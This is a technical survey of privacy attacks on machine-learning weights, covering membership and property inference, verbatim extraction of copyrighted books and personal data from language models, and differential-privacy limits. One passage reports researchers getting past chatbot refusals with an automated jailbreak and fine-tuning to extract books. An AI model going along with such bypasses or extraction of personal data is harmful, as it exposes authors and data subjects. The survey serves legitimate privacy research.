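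ADRA gives the model the beginning of a text and has it write up to 32 continuations. It compares each continuation with the real ending and seven endings from other texts, and scores it by how many of the words and phrases in the best-matching ending it contains. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring continuations more likely. The other endings are included because the model might learn the text during the test if only matches to the real ending were rewarded. After 30 to 200 training steps, the model writes new continuations, and their similarity to the real ending is the membership score.

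A variant, ADRA+, starts from an estimate q, based on the model's token probabilities, of how likely the text is to be a member. The reward is

q · (best match among all eight endings) + (1 − q) · (best match among the seven wrong ones).

If a continuation scores 0.3 against the real ending and its highest score against the others is 0.2, the reward is 0.28 for q = 0.8 and 0.22 for q = 0.2. The real ending therefore counts for more when the text already looks like a member of the training set.

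The table compares ADRA+ with sampling continuations from the unchanged model and with the best of several loss-based attacks. The figures are AUCs for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Texts | Members and non-members differ by | ADRA+ | Sampling only | Best loss-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Date | 0.784 | 0.736 | 0.633 |
| Wikipedia articles | Version of the same article | 0.606 | 0.543 | 0.506 |
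| Research papers | Date | 0.924 | 0.815 | 0.711 |
| AIME contest problems | Year | 0.859 | 0.727 | 0.783 |
| Olympiad problems | Random choice | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.703 |
| Chat logs | Selection for the training mix | 0.656 | 0.569 | 0.662 |

Yin and colleagues report an average gain of 10.7% over the next-best method, but some of the largest gains are on texts that differ by date, the kind of test that had inflated earlier results. The olympiad problems are a cleaner test because the researchers fine-tuned a model on a randomly chosen half of them. On them, ADRA+ only matched a much simpler attack that subtracts the base model's loss from the target's. ADRA+ did better when the candidates were paraphrases (0.685 against 0.601), and it doesn't need a base model for comparison.

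ADRA also scored 0.97 or 0.98 (the paper gives both) at detecting DeepSeek-R1 reasoning texts that a smaller model had trained on. The non-members were Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers to the same problems, so ADRA may have detected R1's style instead of the individual texts. Each test run used at most 128 non-members, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These results are good evidence that the weights contain information that the usual output tests miss, but ADRA can't yet show with confidence that a given text was in the training set.

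### From single records to the whole dataset

Property inference is the attempt to learn a fact about the training set that the owner never meant to release. Ateniese and colleagues warned in 2015 that "it is unsafe to release trained classifiers" for this kind of reason (quoted by Sablayrolles and colleagues). In an example from Ganju and colleagues (cited by Carlini and colleagues), a classifier trained on logs from bitcoin-mining machines revealed whether the machines had been patched against two well-known security flaws.

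An attacker can infer whether a training set has a particular property by training many models on datasets with the property and many on datasets without it, then training a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their weights. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, so the attacker has to sort them in a standard way first or use a classifier that ignores their order.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of a model's fine-tuning data came from each of several domains. The attacker has the weights before and after fine-tuning and some sample texts from every domain. The method creates 15 intermediate models by blending the two sets of weights in different proportions. At each one, it calculates how far a sample text's gradient would push the model towards the fine-tuned weights. If the direction to those weights is (3, 4) and a sports text would push the model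 by (1, 2), the score is (3·1 + 4·2)/5 = 2.2. A business text that would push it by (2, −1) scores 0.4, which suggests that the fine-tuning data contained more sports text than business text. The method averages the scores within each domain and converts the resulting profile into shares with either a fixed formula or a small network trained on models whose mixtures are known.

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2, two small language models, using 40 mixtures of the domains in each of four datasets. The domains were the datasets' own categories, such as news topics or review ratings. An error of 0.05 means the estimated shares were off by 5 percentage points on average.

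| Method | Error on BERT | Error on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference on the sample texts | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The trained network cut the error of membership inference by about a quarter on both models, but the researchers had trained it on 32 other models they had fine-tuned on known mixtures. The fixed formula needs no such models, but on BERT it did worse than membership inference. Blended weights gave better estimates than real checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, perhaps because they follow a smoother path. WARP has not been shown to work on pretraining data, where training starts from random weights that developers rarely publish, or on large models that go through several stages of fine-tuning.

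### What a distilled copy gives away

Some developers have used distillation to protect privacy. They train a "teacher" model on private data, use it to label other data, and release only a "student" model trained on those labels. Although the student is never trained directly on private records, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* that it can still reveal which records the teacher was trained on. They adapted the LiRA attack by building reference models the same way, training a teacher and then a student.

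On average, student models leaked less than their teachers. Some records gained real protection, but many were almost as exposed as before. For the 5% of records that gained least, distillation lowered the attack's accuracy by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less than 5 on both a hospital dataset and a shopping dataset.

Information about a private record reaches the student through the teacher's answers about other records. In one example, training on a photograph of a red parrot made the teacher give slightly more bird-like scores to pictures of other red things. Using predictions on ten other images, only two of which showed birds, the attack could determine with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on the parrot photograph. Leakage was greater when the two datasets were similar.

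The same applies to someone who distils a commercial model without permission. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the copier could test their own copy for records in the original's training set, without querying the original about them. The copy can't contain more information about those records than the answers used to train it did. In these experiments the answers were full lists of probabilities, which carry much more information than the text a chatbot returns.

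## Verbatim text held in language-model weights

A membership test starts from a text the attacker already has, but language models can also reproduce passages of their training text word for word, including passages the attacker has never seen. Researchers call storing a passage in the weights "memorisation" and getting the model to output it "extraction". A chatbot's customers can find only what they manage to extract, while someone with the weights can also calculate how likely the model is to output any given passage, even one it would never output in practice.

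### Calculating the probability of a passage

The probability p that a language model continues a prompt with a particular passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each given the prompt and the earlier tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.912, then p = 0.912⁵⁰, or about 0.01. Someone who has the weights can calculate all 50 probabilities by running the prompt and passage through the model once.

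Without the weights or the scores, the attacker has to sample. The chance that the passage appears at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each sample has a 1% chance of reproducing a text, about 230 samples give a 90% chance of getting it at least once. If the chance per sample is 0.1%, it takes about 2,300. A service can limit the number of queries, train the model to refuse, or block outputs that match known texts, but none of these measures restricts someone who runs the model on their own machine.

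The calculation can only confirm a passage that the attacker already has or guesses. To find unknown text, the attacker has to generate it, which is also easier with the weights. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations after each token. It takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples and finds many passages that simpler methods miss. For the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, always choosing the most likely next token exactly reproduced 0.61% of the endings of Wikipedia passages from its training data. Using the search, the researchers found that 2.57% had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing with at most five tokens changed, added or removed. However, the search returns hundreds of candidates, and the researchers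 used the original text to identify the right ones.

### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculated these probabilities for 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. Starting at the beginning of each book, the researchers prompted the model with 50 tokens and calculated the probability of the next 50. They then moved forward ten characters and repeated this until the end of the book. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

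Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Passages extracted from it covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how much of two books each model would reproduce at higher probabilities.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
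|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three models were trained on Books3, so a model does not necessarily memorise a book in its training data. Memorisation also differed between models of similar size. At the 0.1% threshold, the extracted passages covered about 49% of *The Alchemist* for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B, whose developers have not disclosed whether they used Books3.

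The results also depend on prompt length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. To check that high probabilities indicated memorisation, the researchers ran the same test on books published after the Llama models were trained. In one 2025 novel, no passage had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

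Extracting half of a book gains an attacker little if the prompts require the other half. Researchers avoided this problem with *Harry Potter* by giving Llama 3.1 70B only the opening words, "Mr. and Mrs. D", then having it generate 50 tokens at a time from its own earlier output. They inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model would have ended the text, but gave no other help. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

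### Text too unlikely to appear

The 0.1% threshold leaves out passages that a model has memorised but would rarely produce. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, set the threshold by comparing each book with a newer one by the same author, published after the model was trained. They removed quotations from older works and took the highest probability of any remaining passage in the newer book. If a passage in the older book has a higher probability than that, the author's style and the predictability of English are unlikely to explain it.

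For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold was around 10⁻²¹. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. At 1,000 queries a second, producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only someone with the weights, or with the scores for every token, could detect such a passage in the model. A single comparison book isn't enough to estimate an error rate, so the evidence is weaker for passages just above the threshold.

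### What attackers can extract without the weights

Researchers have also extracted whole books from commercial chatbots. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers bypassed the refusals with a known automated method. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order.

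| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of each of four books, including *1984*, but most attempts on in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. These figures come from single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models.

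For a heavily memorised book, then, leaked weights may save an attacker only some trouble and about $100. They help more when a model has memorised only part of a text or refuses to reproduce it. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its output doesn't show whether the rest of the book is in its weights. Researchers with access to the weights could have measured this directly.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) proposes measuring how well an API protects a text by a lower bound on the average number of queries an attacker needs to extract it. The bound is calculated from each token's rank in the model's predictions. The r-th most likely token can't have a probability above 1/r, whatever sampling settings the customer chooses. If three tokens in a passage rank second and the rest rank first, the passage's probability is at most ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, so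 extracting it with that prompt takes at least eight queries on average. If every token ranks first, the bound guarantees no protection, because a customer who always takes the most likely token gets the passage on the first try. The model's owner and anyone with leaked weights can calculate every rank, but a customer sees few or none.

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights, and this fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of the text of individual books that were not in the fine-tuning data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that this figure is invalid. It counts matches of only five words, while the usual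 minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also pools matches from about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains, and the prompts were detailed summaries that could give away some of the wording.

The tests in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* support Cooper's objection to short matches. OLMo 2 32B completed 7.5% of 10-token endings from Wikipedia articles in its training data, but also about 1.8% of endings from articles written later. For 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Cooper does accept that the longest passages in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which are hundreds of words long, are genuine extraction. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model in the same way, without a provider's restrictions.

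### How much text the weights can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. A model can predict a random sequence better than chance only by memorising it. If a trained model assigns probability p to a sequence, −log₂ p bits are still needed to encode it. If 200 bits are still needed, the model has stored the other 504.

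Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with increasingly large datasets. The total levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision went unused.

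At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which could therefore store only about 0.002 bits per training token. They put the size of the training text at about 7 terabytes, but at a typical four characters per token it would be closer to 60 terabytes.

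The 3.6-gigabyte figure is rough because the models used to measure capacity had at most 20 million parameters. Other experiments gave lower results. Li cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with random labels.

A model with such a low average can still store whole books, because it doesn't store all its training text equally. Suppose memorising a passage takes 3 bits per token beyond what the model could predict anyway. Then 28.8 billion bits would hold 9.6 billion tokens, enough for 96,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each, but only 0.06% of the training text. The real number would be lower, because the model also needs capacity for everything else it learns. Llama 3.1 70B also stored text unevenly, memorising nearly all of *1984* but only about 0.6% of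 passages drawn at random from Books3.

Repetition helps explain which passages a model memorises. Storing a passage that appears 1,000 times in the training data takes about as much capacity as storing one that appears once, but lowers the total training loss up to 1,000 times as much. In the 2025 study of books, the seven largest models had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations common online. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama that one of the books quotes.

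Morris and colleagues saw the opposite when they removed duplicates from ordinary web text. As the dataset grew, the share of training passages that their models could complete fell almost to the level for unseen text. They concluded that the remaining successes came from general prediction, and that reproducing a text doesn't prove memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replies that extraction is good evidence of memorisation if the model is much more likely to produce the text than comparable unseen text. The two findings are compatible, since a famous novel appears online in many copies and excerpts.

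### Finding text similar to the training data

An attacker who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can look for text that would have changed the weights in a similar way. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called SELECT, which searches a large public collection of text. SELECT calculates how training on each candidate text would change the weights, then builds a set of texts that would together move the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones.

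Choosing the best texts individually would produce a set of near-duplicates. Suppose the weights changed by (2, 2), and three texts would move them by (2, 0), (1.9, 0) and (0, 1.5). The first two have the highest individual scores (4 and 3.8, against 3), but together they move the weights only along the first coordinate. The first and third together move them by (2, 1.5), which is much closer to the direction of the actual change. To reduce computation, SELECT uses only the last layer's gradients. Like the WARP method for estimating a dataset's make-up, it also uses blends of the two sets of weights.

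The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models to classify texts, then used SELECT to choose 1,000 Wikipedia passages, labelled by the fine-tuned model. They trained new models on these passages to test how useful the passages were.

| Task | Accuracy with random passages | Accuracy with selected passages | Accuracy with real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 4 classes | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
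| Encyclopedia topics, 14 classes | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The selected passages were much more useful than random ones, but only slightly more similar to the real training data. For news topics, a measure of their distance from the training data fell from 1.11 to 1.07. SELECT can help someone build a substitute dataset, but it can't recover private text that isn't in the public collection.

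### Personal data

Email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth are much shorter than 50 tokens, so the usual test for extraction doesn't apply to them. A model can easily invent a plausible email address, so researchers have to check its output against the training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes prompting GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, 5,000 times with an empty email header. On average, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection of company emails in the model's original training data. An attacker without the training data couldn't easily have told these addresses from invented ones.

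Fine-tuning on private records can expose them much more. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested LLaDA-8B, a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text as well as continue it. The attacker had copies of the Enron emails with the personal details removed and asked the model to fill in the missing details.

| Detail | Exactly right before fine-tuning on the emails | Exactly right after | At most two tokens wrong after |
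|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1.4% | 40.5% | 47.3% |
| Phone numbers | 0.3% | 28.9% | 41.3% |

The large increase shows that the model learned most of these details from the emails instead of guessing them. The paper treats these rates as an upper bound, because the attacker had everything except the missing details. An attacker could have this much if, for example, a court ordered an organisation to release redacted records that it had also used for training.

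Companies may also fine-tune models on their users' conversations, for example in healthcare or legal services. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) considers an attacker who queries such a model to recover a particular user's email address, city or date of birth. Leaked weights would make some of these searches easier. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so an attacker could calculate the probability the model gives each one as the continuation of a sentence about the user. The most likely date could still be wrong, because the model also gives higher probabilities to dates that are common in its training text. Comparing the probabilities with those from the model before fine-tuning, if its weights are public, would partly correct for this.

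*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) measured how often models reproduced 30- and 50-token passages before and after fine-tuning on clinical data for diagnosing disease. Memorisation rose consistently after fine-tuning in both general-purpose and medical models. These rates don't show how often an attacker could connect a record to a person, because a reproduced passage of clinical text doesn't necessarily identify a patient.

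## How far differential privacy limits what leaked weights reveal

The attacks in the last three sections target weights from ordinary training. Differentially private training adds enough random noise that no single record has much effect on the weights. This provably limits what anyone can learn about a record from the weights, however they got them. The strength of the limit depends on a number called ε, on what counts as one record, and on whether the training code implements the method correctly.

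### The definition

A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible weights,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any outcome of training at most about 11% more likely, and with ε = 1, at most about 2.7 times as likely. The number δ allows for rare exceptions to these limits. It should be well below 1/n for a dataset of n records, because an algorithm that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

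Differential privacy protects individual records, not facts about the whole dataset. If 30% of a fine-tuning set is sports text, removing one text hardly changes that share, so property inference can still work on weights trained with differential privacy.

### Private gradient descent

The standard method is a modified form of stochastic gradient descent called DP-SGD. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, describe its steps:

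1. Put each training record in the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Calculate each record's gradient separately, and shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Update the weights with the noisy sum, and repeat for T steps.

If the clipping threshold C is 1 and two records have gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4), clipping shortens the first to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the second unchanged, so the sum is (0.9, 1.2). Adding or removing any record changes the sum by at most 1, and noise of a similar size makes it hard to tell whether the record was included.

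Every step uses the data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. The simplest accounting rule adds up the ε and δ of all the steps, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. This is very pessimistic for DP-SGD. Hayes and colleagues give the approximation

ε ≈ q·√(T·ln(1/δ)) / σ,

so four times as many steps only double ε, and twice as much noise halves it. Developers normally use software that calculates tighter values.

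### Why a later leak costs nothing further

This accounting treats every noisy gradient as if the developer had published it. Anyone with those gradients and the starting weights could calculate every checkpoint, including the final one. Under a property called post-processing, calculations on the output of a differentially private algorithm cannot weaken the guarantee unless they use the private data again. The guarantee therefore still holds if someone steals the weights and uses them to solve the stationarity condition, calculate the probability of a passage or train the model further on other data.

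A thief who has only the final weights may learn much less than the differential privacy guarantee allows. When Hayes and colleagues attacked image classifiers trained with differential privacy at large ε, reconstructions from the full series of gradients were orders of magnitude better than those from the final weights.

Other methods, known as private prediction, protect only a model's answers. One of the first, PATE, trains many models on separate parts of the private data and releases a noisy version of their majority vote. As Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) point out in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, each answer from such methods uses up some of the privacy budget, and a generated passage consists of hundreds of answers, one per token. PMixED, an earlier method for language models, divides a fixed budget among all the tokens it will ever generate, so the more tokens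 it must cover, the closer its output must stay to a public model's.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's method trains 128 adapters (small sets of extra weights) on overlapping parts of the private text and adds noise only where the adapters disagree about the next token. With GPT-2, it kept 74% of the benefit of fine-tuning while limiting membership inference to 51.08% accuracy after a million tokens. But this limit assumes that the attacker never sees the weights. The adapters are trained in the ordinary way, so they would have no protection if they leaked. The method doesn't block memorised text either. When the researchers made some adapters memorise a test passage, the system produced the passage at about the same rate whether or not the adapter it was protecting had memorised it.

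### The limit on membership inference

The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let S be the set of all weights for which an attacker's test concludes that a record was in the training set. If the record was there, the probability that training produces weights in S is the test's true-positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, this probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore

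TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The table shows the limit for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit. Applying the definition to the weights for which the test returns "no" gives the 99.97% in the table, which is just as useless. At smaller ε the limit is strong because it holds for every record, including the most unusual one, not just on average.

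A single pair of ε and δ can make an algorithm look less private than it is. Suppose an algorithm publishes one number with Gaussian noise, and including a record can raise that number by 1.45 standard deviations of the noise. A standard conversion gives ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁵. An attacker who wants to wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-members as members needs a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the value without the record. When the record is included, the published number exceeds that threshold only about 5% of the time. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) also treats privacy as a statistical test, and derives one form of bound for all three risks in its title. It describes earlier ways of converting ε into risk as too pessimistic and inconsistent with each other.

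### Why a large ε can still stop reconstruction

Reconstructing a record requires getting many details right, not just answering the yes-or-no question of membership. Balle and colleagues used this difference to bound the probability of reconstruction. Let κ be the probability that the best guess made without the weights is close enough to the record to count as a reconstruction. If δ = 0, an attacker with the weights succeeds with probability at most κ·e^ε. If training had used some other record instead, the attacker's answer would be independent of the real record and would succeed with probability at most κ. Swapping the real record back in can raise this probability by a factor of at most e^ε.

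The protection therefore depends on how much the attacker already knows. The table shows the limits for ε = 8, assuming all possible values are equally likely.

| What the attacker wants | κ | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One record from a shortlist of 10 | 1/10 | No limit |
| A date of birth within a century | 1/36,500 | 8% |
| A random 16-digit number | 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

Images have so many possible values that even a much larger ε can protect them from reconstruction. Hayes and colleagues gave their attacker every noisy gradient and every training record except the target image. Their best attack began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 photographs. However, they found that how often reconstruction succeeded could vary considerably between DP-SGD settings with the same ε and δ.

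Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, found roughly where protection ends. They measure privacy loss by another number, ρ. For Gaussian noise, ρ is half the square of the largest shift that one record can cause, measured in standard deviations of the noise. In the example with a shift of 1.45, ρ is about 1.05. If a record consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers, their lower bound on the squared reconstruction error simplifies to

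error ≥ e^(−2ρ/d),

where always guessing the average gives an error of 1. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072. If its pixels were independent, ρ = 1.05 would keep the error above 99.9% of that from guessing the average. With ρ = 3,072, the bound falls to 13.5%.

The bound holds for any attack on any private algorithm. To show that reconstruction becomes possible when ρ is much larger than d, the researchers attacked private linear regression, which adds noise to the finished weights. Their attack works back from the best-fit equations, like Balle and colleagues' attack on ordinary linear regression. The added noise causes a relative error at most proportional to d/ρ. The researchers haven't proved a matching result for neural networks.

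Pixels in real photographs are far from independent, so d overstates how hard a photograph is to reconstruct. If the data vary in only s directions and the attacker knows which ones, the transition occurs around ρ = s rather than ρ = d. A medical record with ten numbers would lose its protection at a much smaller ρ than a photograph.

In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) estimate the uncertainty in real image collections from samples and use it to calculate, before training starts, a minimum reconstruction error. For digits, faces and other photographs, they could still rule out perfect reconstruction on average at values of ε above 10, against an attacker who sees every checkpoint. The bound is an average over possible records, so the attacker could reconstruct some individual images with less error.

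Protection against reconstruction alone can fail when the attacker has a list of candidate records. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, consider an attacker who designs the data distribution and lists n²/δ possible records, where δ is now the attacker's allowed chance of failure. The training set is a random sample of n records from this list. The attacker runs a membership test on every candidate and keeps those the test flags. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the list has 100 million candidates, so the test needs a false-positive rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid false alarms. A rate of 0.1%, the usual standard for membership attacks, would produce about 100,000 false alarms.

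This is consistent with the bounds for images, because a blind guess from a list of 100 million is far more likely to be right than one at a photograph. Levi and Dagan also prove that, for a simple high-dimensional learning problem, any algorithm that needs close to the minimum number of examples to be accurate on every distribution exposes a constant fraction of its training set on some distribution. Private algorithms avoid this by using more examples as the dimension grows.

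### What private training costs

Noise and clipping make models less accurate. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr write in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) that existing techniques could not combine high accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8 or less without extra public data. Their own private classifiers reached 88% accuracy only with ε above 3,000, and 91% only with ε above 10⁸.

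The main test case for language models is VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025), by the VaultGemma Team, reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and compares the model with two others trained without differential privacy.

| Model | Easy science questions (ARC-E) | Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
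|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8% | 39.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3% | 61.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1% | 47.9% | 6.0% |

The team estimates that VaultGemma is about five years behind ordinary models. Training took 2,048 chips and 100,000 steps, each on a batch of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over the data. Large batches help because DP-SGD adds noise to the sum of the gradients, and averaging over more sequences dilutes that noise.

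The team found no memorisation in VaultGemma when they prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages. None of its continuations matched the next 50 tokens, even approximately, whereas every earlier and later Gemma model they tested reproduced some training text. This test would miss passages that a model has memorised but rarely produces, although the differential privacy guarantee limits that kind of memorisation too.

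*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that private models also make more false statements. The models wrote encyclopedia articles, and another model checked each claim. On science topics, an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same data mixture. GPT-2 XL, trained before any of the original articles existed, scored 39.1%.

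The researchers then trained GPT-2 on invented facts to measure how often each one had to appear before the model learned it. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, it didn't learn the facts even at that frequency. The training algorithm can't distinguish a rare fact from a private detail, so it suppresses both.

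Many developers could save compute by starting from a public model and adding noise only while fine-tuning on private data, but the noise can remove most of the benefit of fine-tuning. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on articles about recent AI topics, its accuracy rose from 32.9% to 37.7% without noise, but only to 33.8% with noise at ε = 16. The VaultGemma team warn that private fine-tuning does not protect the pretraining data, which leaked weights would still expose.

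### What counts as one record

Each guarantee protects a particular unit of data rather than a person. The unit is one image for the image classifiers, a sequence of 1,024 tokens for VaultGemma, and a sequence of 512 tokens for Ramesh and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

If someone's data fill k records, the guarantee for all of them together has an ε k times as large, because each record changed contributes another factor of e^ε. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and its guarantee counts each copy separately. Its ε is 2 for one sequence but 14 for seven copies, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to 1.2 million. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 sequences, so ε for the whole book is 196. These are worst-case limits, and the memorisation test suggests the actual leakage is much smaller.

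A developer can use differential privacy to protect each person, rather than each record, by clipping the person's combined contribution, but hiding a larger contribution takes more noise. This protection still fails if other people write about the person. For example, if ten colleagues mention someone's illness in their emails, removing any one person's emails would leave the information in the data. Levi and Dagan cite this mismatch between private information and individual records as a weakness of differential privacy for natural language.

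### Deduplication, regularisation and other weaker measures

Removing duplicates from the training data takes much less computation than private training. It reduces memorisation of repeated text and stops extra copies from weakening a formal privacy guarantee, but it doesn't protect a record that is exposed because it is unusual. Ordinary regularisation isn't reliable either, since weight decay made some networks' training images easier to reconstruct.

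Researchers have proposed many other defences without a proof, and have usually tested them by running membership inference on a whole dataset. Aerni and colleagues show that this can be misleading, using a deliberately flawed defence that protects everyone except one person, whose membership it reveals. With enough other people in the dataset, it passes the usual tests. Aerni and colleagues also found a milder version of this problem in real data. They used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models to measure how exposed each image was at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack found 4% of members overall, but it found the most exposed image 99.9% of the time that image was in the training set.

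They then retested five defences with attacks adapted to each one, using 500 "canaries", images chosen to be as exposed as the most exposed real images. The table shows the share of the training-set canaries that the attacks identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Canaries | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss above a set level | Mislabelled images | About 30–70% |
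| HAMP | Mainly randomises the confidence scores it returns | Mislabelled images | About 30–70% |
| DFKD | Trains a student model on synthetic images | Mislabelled images | 72% |
| SELENA | Teaches a student about each image using only teachers that never saw it | Mislabelled images with duplicates | 53% |
| Self-supervised learning | Learns most of its features without labels | Images from another dataset | Up to 65% |

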